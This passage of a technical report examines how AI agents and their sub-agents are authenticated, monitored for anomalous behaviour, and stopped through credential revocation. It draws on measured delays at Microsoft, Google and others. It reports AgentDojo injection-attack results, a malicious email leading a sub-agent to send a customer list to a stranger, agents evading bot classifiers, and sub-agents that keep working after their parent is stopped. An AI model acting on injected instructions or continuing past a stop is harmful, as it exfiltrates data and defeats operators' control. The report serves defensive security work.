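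By September 2026, the IETF's WIMSE working group, which handles identities for running programs, had adopted the agent authentication draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft. That draft is still not a standard.

### What researchers have tested

*Bounded Agents* has the most test results. Muruaga assumed that an attacker had already fooled the model, and inserted the harmful call straight after the agent's first legitimate one. His checks cut the success rate of attempts to leak data from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four domains of AgentDojo, a set of simulated attacks on agents. Manipulation attacks were harder to stop, and their success rate fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of calls on an idle machine. They also interfered with legitimate work, lowering the benchmark's usefulness score by 8.6 percentage points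 in one setting and 13.9 in another.

Those attacks test whether the checks block a bad call. There is less evidence about delegation, only a proof and 99 test scenarios with chains two to eight levels deep. Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach more than its parent if it inherits the parent's count of how much of the budget is already used. But the proof compares each agent only with the one above it. Suppose the job may take ten irreversible actions and has used four when the orchestrator starts 20 sub-agents. Each sub-agent can take six more, the same as its parent, but if they count separately, they can take 120 in total. The operator therefore needs one shared count, as with call limits.

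Ibrahim and Li's framework of June 2026 keeps delegation in the authorization system instead of the token. The system stores a graph of who has delegated to whom, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds", and checks it when an agent makes a request. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while it runs inside the company network. The agent needs both her existing permission and a valid delegation, and the company doesn't have to rewrite its access rules. A change to the graph can take effect at the next check, without waiting for a token to expire. However, the graph has to be available for all 300 calls a minute.

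Ibrahim and Li prove that their additions preserve the company's existing rules and authorise agents correctly, and they measure the extra running time on large artificial sets of permissions. They don't show whether employees or orchestrators would write delegations narrow enough to meaningfully limit what agents can do.

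## Judging from behaviour whether an account is in trouble

A sub-agent can misuse even a narrow token, and a thief can steal one. The token looks the same in either case, so security teams watch how the account behaves. Identity providers run most of their behaviour checks around the login and designed those checks for the habits of people.

### Unfamiliar places and impossible journeys

Most people log in from a few devices in a few places. Okta compares the device with those in the last 20 successful logins and the internet address with those in the last 50, according to its *About behavior types*. Microsoft also compares the location, browser and network. Its check stays off for at least a new user's first five days, while the algorithm learns their habits.

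Providers also calculate how fast a user would have had to travel between two logins. Okta's default limit is 805 km/h, roughly the speed of an airliner. Okta's *Add a velocity behavior* gives the example of a login from New York followed an hour later by one from Los Angeles. An administrator can set Okta to require another login factor in such cases.

Suppose the 20 sub-agents log in to the employee's account, half of them from a data centre in Virginia and half from one in Frankfurt. If a login from each site arrives ten seconds apart, the implied travel speed is more than two million km/h. The alarm correctly shows that she did not make both logins herself, but anyone who concludes from it that a thief has her account would be wrong.

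Microsoft's travel check ignores places that colleagues regularly use, which reduces false alarms. Once many employees run agents in a Virginia data centre, logins from there no longer stand out. A thief who rents a server in the same place might also go unnoticed.

Login checks also cover little of an agent's work. With one-hour tokens, each sub-agent contacts the identity provider about once an hour and makes 900 calls to other services in between.

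### Session limits and login attempts

An idle timeout ends a session after a period without activity, assuming the person has left. Like the inactivity limits on refresh tokens, it never stops a sub-agent that works all night. If all 20 sub-agents share a session, one stuck in a loop can keep it open for the others. An open session therefore no longer shows that a person is there.

A maximum session time ends a session even if it is still active. If the employee logged in at 2 p.m. and the limit is 12 hours, the job stops at 2 a.m., halfway through. An operator who raises the limit to let the job finish also gives a thief more time to use a stolen session.

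Limits on login attempts work because people mistype a password a few times, while someone guessing passwords fails far more often. *Understand Access Risk Factors*, from the identity provider JumpCloud, describes comparing failed logins with the user's average over rolling 24-hour periods. JumpCloud also flags a surge in the total number of logins.

Agents can trigger warnings about both failed logins and login surges. If an administrator replaces the agents' client secret at 11 p.m. and the sub-agents keep retrying with the old one at their normal pace, they produce 300 failed logins a minute. Even when everything works, 20 logins at 10 p.m. are a surge for an employee who normally logs in twice a day. JumpCloud considers factors in combination, so it may treat an unusual hour alone as somebody working late. But the evening job can combine an unusual hour with an unusual place and device.

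### Telling people from programs

Bot detection is meant to separate people from programs by how they use a web page. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested four classifiers trained to label visitors as human or bot. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three classifiers labelled 30%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the sessions as human, and the fourth labelled them all as bots.

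When Choudhary and colleagues added "agent" as a third label, the classifiers caught every agent session, even when the agent replayed a real person's mouse movements. They could do so because the software controlling the browser clicks without producing the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. But the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read web pages, so the classifiers may have partly learned to distinguish the tasks.

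*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) avoided this problem by giving people and seven AI browsing agents the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and using a forum. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one of the agents. The paper's own system, which also used differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement, caught all seven.

Even with better detection, a website still has to decide what to do with the agents it detects. Blocking them all would also block those that employees have authorised. Choudhary and colleagues mention a Cloudflare scheme in which agents identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, so that sites can apply separate rules to them. None of this applies to sub-agents that call a service directly with a token, since they don't use a mouse or load a page.

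### Microsoft's checks for service accounts and agents

Entra has separate risk detection for service accounts and for AI agents registered with it. For service accounts, it learns a baseline of normal logins over 2 to 60 days. It raises an alarm when a later login has an unfamiliar property, such as the network address, country, type of credential or service requested. Microsoft warns that an authorised configuration change may also trigger the alarm, so moving an agent to another cloud region could set it off.

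Microsoft lists six detections for agents. Three depend on the agent's behaviour: trying to reach a resource it doesn't usually use, logging in more often than usual, or failing to reach something it has no permission for. The other three cover an agent acting for a user already considered at risk, a match with known attack patterns, and an administrator's report that the agent is compromised.

An agent that is working properly can produce all three behavioural signals in one evening. For example, an orchestrator given a new kind of task might need a new service and start 20 sub-agents instead of its usual five, one of which tries a tool it isn't allowed to use. An ordinary server program does the same work every night, so a change in its behaviour is a stronger sign of trouble.

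Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules for issuing tokens, can use these risk levels. It offers fewer options for programs than for people.

| | Employee | Service account | Agent with its own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| When detection runs | Partly during login, partly afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards |
| Time to learn normal behaviour | At least five days for unfamiliar logins | 2 to 60 days | Microsoft gives no figure |
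| What a risk rule can do | Ask for a second factor or new password, or block | Block | Block |

*Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026) lists the controls that did not apply to agents in January, including second factors, device checks, location rules and session length limits. Microsoft has since added device and network checks for agents that have their own user account and run on managed virtual PCs. For an agent that logs in with its own identity, the only option is still to block access.

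The rules also leave gaps that an administrator could easily miss:

- If no rule exists, Entra allows every token request from an agent by default, according to Microsoft.
- An agent that uses an API key never asks Entra for a token, so no rule applies to it.
- When an agent acts on the employee's behalf, Microsoft applies the rules for users, so a rule that blocks high-risk agents has no effect.
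- A rule for "all users" leaves out the user accounts that belong to agents.

By August, customers also needed a Microsoft Agent 365 licence to use the rules for agents, according to Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

### Whose behaviour the log records

If the sub-agents use the employee's own token, their work becomes part of her record. Night-time activity, data-centre addresses and thousands of file reads gradually become normal for her account. Someone who later steals her token and copies files at 3 a.m. then looks less unusual than they would have without the sub-agents' activity.

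A shared identity for the agents has a similar effect. Suppose sub-agent 7 goes wrong and goes from making 15 calls a minute to 45. Its own record would show a threefold increase, but the shared record would show a rise from 300 to 330, or 10%, which could be ordinary variation.

CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* traces the problem to the standard access token format, which has fields for the subject, the client (the same for all 20 sub-agents) and the scope, but none for the particular agent or its relationship to the user. CrowdStrike defines a particular agent, or instance, as one continuing task or session, since a single task may move between several running processes.

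Which calls are normal for an agent depends on its relationship to the person or case it is acting for. CrowdStrike contrasts a programmer asking Claude Code to do something in GitHub with an agent that picks up an employee's personnel case from a queue. The second agent may have general permission to read salary data, but for this case it should read only that employee's salary. A log that records the agent but not the case isn't enough to check this.

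SC Media gives the example of a log entry that contains only "agent-service-account called expenses-api", as an ordinary log may. A useful entry would identify the agent, the person it acted for, the operation (such as reading a balance) and the account involved. Token exchange can already carry the first two in its actor and subject fields. Each resource server would have to record the operation and the account, and investigators would need a common task identifier to follow the task from one service to the next. CrowdStrike reports that participants at an identity workshop in April 2026 agreed that the industry needs standard fields.

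Giving every sub-agent its own identity creates another problem, because a sub-agent that exists for eight hours has no history and would be gone before even a two-day learning period ended. An operator could instead compare it with its 19 siblings, or with earlier sub-agents that did the same job. Few can do so now, because current agent frameworks don't keep baselines from one session to the next, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

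### What tests have measured

There appears to be no published test of how often an identity provider's login checks misjudge legitimate agents, and Microsoft's descriptions of its agent detections include no error rates. The closest tests use other kinds of data.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tried to find unapproved agents on a Windows computer. They wrote 12 simple agents and chose nine harmless workloads. Three of the workloads were "behavioural twins", copies of an agent's script that contacted an ordinary service, such as a package index, instead of an AI model. They ran each agent and workload five times.

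Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged programs that held an encrypted connection to the outside and also started a command shell. One of the rules considered only script interpreters such as Python. The rules caught nine and ten of the 12 agents but also flagged four of the nine harmless workloads, including all three twins, so about 30% of their alarms were false. Canale and Soulis point out that a rule based only on behaviour must treat programs that behave identically the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the twin.

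The researchers' own detector also looked up which service the program was contacting. It caught all 12 agents in most runs and flagged no harmless programs. They acknowledge that this result makes the detector look better than it is, because they had used some of the test cases to correct it and scanned each agent seconds after it started. When they scanned at random moments, the detector caught one agent, which closed its connection between calls, in only 15 of 40 scans.

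Canale and Soulis looked for unapproved agents, whereas *TraceAegis* (2025) addresses how to notice when an approved agent has gone wrong. At a network gateway, it collects each tool call's input, output and position in the sequence, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, and classifies the whole run as normal or abnormal. An identity provider could not do this from its login records because it never receives the tool calls.

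### The cost of a false alarm and of a late one

False alarms limit how useful behaviour checks are to a security team. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a company with 200 employees and 23 internal services, and hid attacks among 415,000 events a day. Checks that compared each person, device and service with its own past found 56% of the attacks and raised 317 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the checks found 7% of the attacks.

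Combining weak signals about linked accounts worked much better. The best method found 71% of the attacks while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. A complete system with an AI model at the end found 61% with about six false alarms a day, but only 17% when the attacks were of types Canale had not used for tuning. The simulation included no AI agents and assumed ideal logs that identify every account. Agents that share an identity would probably make the results worse.

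A false alarm barely interrupts a person, who approves a prompt on her phone and carries on. An unattended agent can't approve a prompt, and in Microsoft Entra its medium or high risk level stays until somebody fixes or dismisses the risk. If Entra refuses to renew the sub-agents' tokens at 11 p.m. and the administrator arrives at 8 a.m., the job loses its last seven hours, or 126,000 calls. Microsoft's risk report has a "Confirm safe" option for false positives, so blocking risky agents can also block legitimate ones, although the company's deployment guidance says legitimate agents are unaffected.

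Late alarms are harmful too. If someone reads an alert after 20 minutes, the sub-agents have already made 6,000 calls, about 48 of them irreversible at Anthropic's 0.8% rate. Microsoft's real-time detections take another five to ten minutes to appear in its reports, which adds 1,500 to 3,000 calls. Its offline detections, the only kind it has for agents, can take up to 48 hours to appear, long after the evening job has finished.

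In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026) describe how Google wants AI systems to investigate suspicious activity in minutes instead of hours or days, and to feed the results straight into access decisions. At five calls a second, an agent can still make 1,500 calls during a five-minute investigation, so only an automatic response, like the revocations Parakhin simulated, would limit the damage much. But it would also act on every false alarm. If one alarm in ten is real, it would interrupt nine healthy jobs for each one that needed stopping.

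False alarms would do less harm if the response stopped short of a full block. Valente and Zalewski want restrictions that can remove some or all of an account's access and tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. An operator could let a suspect sub-agent keep reading files but stop it from sending mail or deleting anything until the morning. A false alarm would then delay part of the job, though a thief could still read whatever the sub-agent can.

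### A known agent with a bad request

With better identification, an investigator could see which agent made a call and for whom, but not whether the call should have happened. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares using the identity systems now being built for agents to knowing who is at the door but not whether to open it. If a malicious email causes sub-agent 7 to send a customer list to a stranger, the call still comes from the right agent with a valid token, at the usual pace and from the usual address, so it may not stand out among 300 calls a minute.

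In an example from Valente and Zalewski, an agent called SalesGenie is authorised to read sales reports but requests a confidential planning document. The agent and the user behind it both have valid certificates, so Google's older model allows the request. Their proposed system would also consider facts about the task and the data that no login record contains: that the user works only on financial-services customers in one region, that she has recently tried to open other files unrelated to her work, and that the document is for company-level reporting.

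The proposal still relies partly on human habits. One of its warning signs is a person opening 500% more files than her colleagues, yet the 20 sub-agents make 50 times as many calls as she would. Several of its challenges, such as touching a security key or taking a selfie, need someone at the computer. Valente and Zalewski report no error rates for their design, so it is unclear how often the system would mistake an unusual but legitimate request for a harmful one.

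## Withdrawing a credential and how long that takes

An alarm at 11 p.m. helps only if somebody can stop the sub-agents' calls. Withdrawing a credential changes a record at its issuer, but the calls continue until the resource servers act on that change. In the evening job, each minute of delay allows 300 more calls.

A resource server can learn of a credential's withdrawal in several ways. Some are slow, some cause heavy traffic, and they behave differently when a connection fails.

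### Letting the token run out

The simplest method is to refuse to renew the credential and wait for it to expire. In Microsoft's Entra, access tokens usually last 60 to 90 minutes. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, by the German security company ERNW, an access token already issued can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the employee's account and revokes her refresh tokens. In 90 minutes the sub-agents can make 27,000 calls.

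A network fault can't delay a token's expiry, because the resource server needs no message to enforce it, only a correct clock. But a fault at the authorization server can stop the sub-agents from renewing their tokens, and the job then ends within 90 minutes even though nobody withdrew anything.

Some services reject tokens before they expire. In tests described by ERNW, the researcher Fabian Bader found that Microsoft Graph, which programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data, sometimes refused ordinary tokens early after an administrator deleted or disabled the account. He ran each test only once, so an operator should still plan for tokens to work for their full lifetime.

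### Telling the issuer

The revocation endpoint is a web address at the authorization server where a client can report that it no longer needs a token. Lodderstedt and colleagues define the exchange:

1. The client sends the token, together with its own credentials if it has any.
2. The authorization server checks that it issued the token to this client, and refuses the request if it didn't.
3. The server invalidates the token and confirms. It also confirms if the token was already invalid, because the client could do nothing useful with an error.

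Authorization servers that offer the endpoint must be able to revoke refresh tokens. Revoking access tokens is only a recommendation.

The check in step 2 prevents an administrator from using the endpoint to stop somebody else's client. The orchestrator can hand back its tokens when the job ends at 6 a.m., but an attacker who controls the orchestrator has no reason to do so. Administrators have to rely on whatever the provider's console offers. The IETF draft *Global Token Revocation* would let a security tool or an outside identity provider order an authorization server to cancel all of a user's tokens and make her log in again. That would stop the evening job and everything else she has running. The February 2026 version was set to expire on 29 August.

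A successful revocation request also updates only the authorization server, so a resource server that checks tokens locally doesn't detect the change. Resource servers check Entra's tokens locally, and ERNW notes that Entra has no revocation endpoint.

If the authorization server is temporarily unavailable and answers a revocation request with a 503 error, the client must assume that the token still exists and may try again later. An orchestrator that revokes its tokens just before it shuts down won't be running to retry, so some other program has to keep a list of the tokens and repeat the request.

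### Asking the issuer on every call

Introspection on every call makes a withdrawal take effect at the next call, but it requires the 300 queries a minute calculated earlier. Entra doesn't offer introspection either. According to ERNW, Microsoft's reason is that an extra round trip for every call would be too expensive at its scale.

Richer doesn't say what a resource server should do when it can't reach the authorization server. If the operator refuses all calls, the job loses 3,000 calls in a ten-minute outage. If the operator accepts them, a token that an administrator has just withdrawn keeps working until the connection returns, and anyone who can disrupt the connection can keep the token working longer.

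The token's format limits this choice. A signed token contains a scope and an expiry time, so the resource server can fall back on checking those. If the token is a meaningless string, the server has nothing to check, and refusal is the only sensible option. Richer does cover a related case, saying that an authorization server that receives the query but lacks the information to determine the token's state should report the token as inactive.

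### Publishing a list

An issuer can also publish the status of many credentials at once. Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that websites and many programs use to prove their identity, have done this for years with certificate revocation lists. They also answer queries about single certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). According to *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), the lists scaled poorly, and OCSP queries told a third party which website somebody was visiting. With OCSP stapling, a website supplies a recent reply about its own certificate, which solves some of these problems but makes the information older.

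Their own design shrinks the list to as little as one bit per token. The authorization server writes the list's address and a position in the list into each token it issues. If an administrator withdraws sub-agent 7's token, the server changes the bit at that position and signs a new list. The file service downloads the list, verifies the signature and looks up the bits for all 20 sub-agents in the same file. A list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. With two bits per token, the list can also mark a token as suspended, so an administrator could pause a sub-agent and later let it resume with the same token.

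Two fields determine the delay. `ttl` gives the number of seconds after which a newer list may be available, and `exp` gives the moment after which nobody may rely on the list. Suppose the authorization server signs a new list every five minutes and sets `ttl` to the same interval. Looker and colleagues recommend that a resource server count the five minutes from its own download, which spreads the downloads out. In the worst case, it downloads a list just before the next one appears and keeps it for five more minutes, so a token can keep working for almost ten minutes after its withdrawal, long enough for about 3,000 calls. For critical uses, the draft lets resource servers count from the moment of signing instead. That cuts the worst case to about five minutes and 1,500 calls, but all resource servers then download at the same moment.

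During an outage, the resource server can keep using its last list until the list's `exp`. If `exp` is an hour after signing, the outage can stretch the window to an hour and 18,000 calls, the same as with a one-hour token and no list. An operator who wants short windows has to keep `exp` short and accept that a long outage will stop the job.

The IETF has approved the design, and in November 2026 the draft was in final editing before publication. An earlier IETF draft for a list of revoked OAuth tokens expired without adoption, according to ERNW.

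### Pushing the news

With pushed events, the issuer notifies the resource server when something changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how a transmitter and a receiver set up a stream of these events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events, such as the end of a session or a changed credential. Both became final specifications in September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, 2025).

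The transmitter sends each receiver only one message per withdrawal, and the delay can be as short as the network allows. If a message is lost, the transmitter resends it until the receiver confirms that it has processed it. Tulshibagwale (2023), writing for the identity company SGNL, concludes that the protocol guarantees delivery. However, it guarantees only that the event arrives eventually, and an operator of fast agents needs it to arrive quickly. If the part of the mail service that receives events is down for half an hour while the rest of it works, the sub-agents can make another 9,000 calls before the event arrives.

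Tulshibagwale also notes that the transmitter may choose which events to include. A receiver can ask for events about particular users, but it may not receive all of them.

A receiver can also collect events at intervals, which adds up to one interval to the delay but lets the receiver notice when a request fails. When it waits for pushed events, it can't tell a broken connection from a period with no events unless the two sides also exchange test messages. The interoperability profile that the OpenID Foundation (2026) drafted in July requires transmitters to support both methods. That profile isn't final. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September to make changes and restart the review.

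The table applies these methods to 20 sub-agents that hold one-hour tokens and send all their calls to one resource server. It leaves out the revocation endpoint, which changes only the issuer's record.

| Method | Longest delay | Extra traffic | If the connection to the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for expiry | 60 minutes | None | The delay stays the same |
| Introspection on every call | Almost none | 18,000 queries an hour | The service refuses every call or accepts unchecked tokens |
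| Introspection, replies stored for a minute | 1 minute | About 1,200 queries an hour | The same, once the stored replies run out |
| Status list, new every five minutes | 5 to 10 minutes | 12 downloads an hour | The old list stays in use until it expires |
| Pushed event | Seconds | One event per withdrawal | Tokens work until the event arrives or they expire |

### What happens when somebody deletes a key

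These delays come from the design of each method. Large providers also copy each change to thousands of servers, which adds a delay that outsiders can learn only by measuring it.

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) measured how long Google's API keys, which programs send with each call in place of a login, keep working after deletion. His employer, the security company Aikido, ran ten trials over two days. In each trial, it created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until no valid reply had come back for several minutes. It also tested two other kinds of Google credential. The first six rows of the table come from Leon, including an earlier researcher's figure for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The last two come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, which gives Google's own estimates of how long changes to its access rules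 take to apply.

| Change | Time until it takes effect | Calls by the sub-agents in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted Google API key, longest trial | Almost 23 minutes | 6,900 |
| Deleted Google API key, median trial | About 16 minutes | 4,800 |
| Deleted Google API key, shortest trial | Almost 8 minutes | 2,400 |
| Deleted Gemini API key in the newer format | About 1 minute | 300 |
| Deleted Google service-account key | About 5 seconds | 25 |
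| Deleted AWS access key | About 4 seconds | 20 |
| Edited Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | 600, possibly 2,100 or more |
| Changed membership of a Google group | Typically several minutes, possibly hours | 18,000 for each hour |

The API keys stopped working on some of Google's servers before others, so a minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Leon's team then repeated the test five times from machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and Singapore. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% from the United States and Europe and 22% from Singapore. At 49%, roughly 3,400 of the 6,900 calls would get through. Agents that retry refused calls would get more of their work done, since the next attempt may reach a server that still accepts the key.

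The person who deletes the key sees none of this. Google's confirmation message reads "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." The key disappears from the console, and the owner can't speed up the deletion or check whether it has finished. Google's usage graph still shows successful calls with the key, but it groups refused calls from all deleted keys under one label, so an investigator can't tell a thief's failed attempts from those of a forgotten program using an old key. Leon advises treating a deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching the graph during that time.

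The delay also undermines the common precaution of creating a key for one task and deleting it afterwards. If a sub-agent finishes its task in five minutes, its API key could keep working for more than 20 minutes after the task ends.

Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", saying the delay was a known property of the system. It reopened the report on 22 May 2026 and classed it as P0, its label for the most urgent bugs. Google appears not to have publicly announced a fix since then. Leon argues that the five-second delay for service-account keys proves Google can do better at its scale. That is reasonable, although an outsider can't know how differently Google stores the two kinds of key.

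Leon's request rate is close to the five calls a second in the running example, so his figures fit it well. They are less useful for faster agents. Leon notes that a higher rate might reveal a longer window, since more requests would reach more servers. Ten trials also don't establish a maximum. If all deletions behave alike, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer to take effect than any of the ten. The figures also apply only to API keys, so they can't be used to estimate how long revocation takes for an OAuth token that a sub-agent gets through token exchange.

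According to Google's documentation, adding somebody to a group generally takes effect faster than removing them. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* describes the same pattern for encryption keys. A newly enabled key version works at once, but a disabled one typically remains usable for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours.

### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

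Microsoft runs one of the largest systems for pushed withdrawals, continuous access evaluation (CAE), which is based on the OpenID profile. Entra notifies services such as Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams when an administrator disables or deletes a user, revokes all her refresh tokens or resets her password. It also notifies them when she changes her password, when multifactor authentication is switched on for her account, or when Entra rates her as high-risk. The service then refuses her tokens even if they haven't expired and returns a claims challenge, an error that directs the client to Entra for a new token. Entra checks all its conditions again and asks her to log in.

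Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns that a response can take up to 15 minutes, or 4,500 calls. ERNW measured the delay in four services by sending a request every ten seconds after each event, and ran the test three times for each combination of service and event.

| Withdrawal | Delay | Calls by the sub-agents in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Request from outside the permitted network | None | 0 |
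| Most events, SharePoint and Teams | 10 to 40 seconds | 50 to 200 |
| Most events, Exchange | Often up to 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| High user risk, all services | Often 2 to 5 minutes | 600 to 1,500 |

Microsoft Graph was the least predictable of the four, with delays ranging from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW acknowledges that three runs per combination are too few to establish a typical or maximum delay. The ten-second interval makes the measurements of short delays imprecise. ERNW also had to infer everything from the services' replies, because outsiders can't see the messages between Entra and the services.

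The delay is much longer if the administrator picks the wrong control. A change to the employee's group membership or to an access rule can take up to a day to reach the services, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours in some cases. A day is longer than the evening job, so the sub-agents could make all their remaining calls. To stop them within minutes, the administrator has to revoke the employee's sessions explicitly.

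Reversing a mistake is also slow. If an administrator disables the employee because of a false alarm and immediately re-enables her, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to accept her again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. The job loses up to 12,000 Exchange calls in that time.

For service accounts, the system covers much less. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it works only for calls to Microsoft Graph. It doesn't support managed identities, which are accounts that Microsoft's cloud creates for programs so that developers needn't handle secrets. The program's developer also has to opt in by declaring that the program can handle a claims challenge. Entra then pushes an event when an administrator disables or deletes the account, or when the account is rated high risk. If the sub-agents log in with a service account and read files from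 Azure Storage, the storage service receives none of these events, and the sub-agents' tokens work until they expire.

CAE coverage is limited for users' tokens too. ERNW requested tokens for 780 of Microsoft's own services and could read 740 of them. Only 33, or 4.5%, were marked as supporting CAE. Azure Storage, Azure Key Vault (which holds passwords and encryption keys) and the management interface for Azure showed no support, and other companies have no public way to connect their services directly. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that Microsoft added Power Platform, its toolkit for building business applications, to the supported services in August.

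Using a service that supports CAE doesn't guarantee protection, because the client chooses in each request whether to ask for a CAE token. ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs often requested ordinary tokens, probably because older programs can't handle a claims challenge and would fail. The client making this choice may also be the one the administrator is trying to shut out.

### Long tokens or short ones

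Because withdrawals are pushed, Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours instead of about one. Microsoft says the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security, because events can now end access without waiting for the token to expire.

Graslie largely agrees in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*. An administrator can stop a 28-hour token within minutes but has to wait up to an hour for an ordinary one, so the shorter token is worse for revocation. She notes that a client outside the CAE system never gets a 28-hour token and keeps the one-hour limit. This partly addresses the concern about the 4.5%, since a service without CAE doesn't combine long tokens with missing events.

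ERNW objects that the argument holds only if the list includes every relevant event and every message arrives promptly. The list omits removing a role from a user, for example, and the high-risk event requires a more expensive licence. Office 365 IT Pros similarly calls Microsoft's position reasonable only if all clients and applications take part. In the author's small organisation, 30 days of logs showed CAE tokens in only three applications.

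How often the push has to work can be estimated. Let *p* be the share of withdrawals that never reach the service. A withdrawal comes on average halfway through a token's life, so a missed one leaves 14 hours, or 840 minutes, of a 28-hour token. If the others take Microsoft's full 15 minutes, the average windows are

28-hour token with pushed events = (1 − *p*) × 15 + *p* × 840 minutes

one-hour token without them = 30 minutes

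The two are equal when *p* is about 1.8%, or one missed withdrawal in 55. Above that, the one-hour token is safer on average. With a five-minute delay, closer to what ERNW measured, the threshold rises to about 3%, or one in 33. Nobody outside Microsoft knows the real share. It also depends on what administrators do. If an administrator removes a role and expects the sub-agents to stop, that counts as a missed withdrawal even though every message arrived.

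Long-lived tokens are also riskier when nobody notices a theft. A thief who copies only an access token can use it for up to 28 hours instead of one, and no event ends that access sooner. At the sub-agents' pace, that is 504,000 calls instead of 18,000.

An operator can use one-hour tokens and also have pushed events revoke them. The average window is then between 15 and 30 minutes, whatever the value of *p*. ERNW found that an administrator can get this combination in Entra by setting a rule for how often users must log in. Any interval returns CAE tokens to the usual 60 to 90 minutes, so the administrator can choose one longer than the evening job to avoid interrupting it. Microsoft may also be granting the long lifetime less often than its documentation suggests, since only 7 of the 33 services issued long-lived tokens in ERNW's tests.

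The remaining argument for long tokens is reliability, because each renewal needs a working authorization server. If the server fails for three hours, sub-agents with one-hour tokens lose two to three hours of work, or 36,000 to 54,000 calls, while 28-hour tokens would keep them working. The renewal load is trivial for the 20 sub-agents, which renew one-hour tokens about 160 times in eight hours, but for a provider with hundreds of millions of users, the difference between hourly and daily renewal is significant. For a single company's unattended agents, short tokens with pushed events are the better choice, because a stopped job is usually easier to repair than seven hours of calls that somebody meant to stop. Short tokens alone are the fallback for services that can't receive events.

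### Credentials that nobody withdraws

All these delays are counted from the moment somebody orders a revocation. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) counted leaked credentials that had never been revoked. The company, which makes a tool for finding leaked secrets, searched a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories. In July 2026 it tried each credential it found with the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. The median one had been public for 784 days, about 49,000 times as long as the longest window in Leon's trials. The oldest dated from 2009.

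GitHub now blocks uploads that contain a credential it recognises, and Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which such credentials become public. But just under 200,000 of the credentials that still worked appeared after GitHub turned the block on by default, and 51.8% of all the credentials that still worked have a format the block doesn't recognise.

Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes an open standard under which every leaked key would be "dead, or dying" within 60 seconds of discovery. The evening job would make about 300 calls in that time. But the 60 seconds begin only when somebody finds the key and reports it, and half of the credentials in Truffle Security's search had been open to anyone for more than two years.

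## Stopping an agent together with its sub-agents and queued work

Suppose the employee checks her phone at 11 p.m., sees that the job has gone wrong and stops the orchestrator, and an administrator revokes its token. The tokens that the sub-agents got through token exchange may keep working, which allows up to 18,000 more calls if the tokens last an hour. A sub-agent whose credential still works after its parent has stopped is called an orphaned sub-agent, or in some papers a zombie agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that sub-agents can also carry on when the parent is still running but has changed its plan.

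### What the orchestrator leaves behind

Revoking the sub-agents' tokens may not end the job either, because services may have accepted work that no longer depends on those tokens. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations among the things that can outlive the program that created them. In the evening job, these might be:

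- At 10:50 p.m. a sub-agent puts a request to email a supplier into a queue. A mail program picks it up at 11:20 and sends the email with its own credential.
- A sub-agent schedules an export of customer records for 6 a.m.
- A sub-agent asks a payment provider to set aside 500 euros. The provider checked the token at that point and may not check it again when it completes the payment.

Stopping an agent can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Somebody has to disable that task before stopping the agent, and they can only do so if there is a record of it that the agents cannot change.

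Administrators usually rely on a message or status to know that a job has stopped. Zhu and Wang compare what the common messages and statuses prove.

| What the administrator sees | What it proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms a cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to carry it out | The work underneath may finish |
| The orchestrator's process has ended | That one process has ended | Sub-agents, queues and schedules may continue |
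| The authorization server confirms a revocation | It no longer considers that token valid | Other tokens derived from it may work, and services may finish work they have accepted |
| A service reports that it has nothing left to do | That service is idle | A message from another service may be about to arrive |

### Cancelled calls that finish anyway

A cancellation can fail even inside a single program. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Each test program started a tool call, cancelled the run and recorded whether the tool's action still took place after the framework reported the cancellation. The tests used no AI model, so the results reflect only the frameworks.

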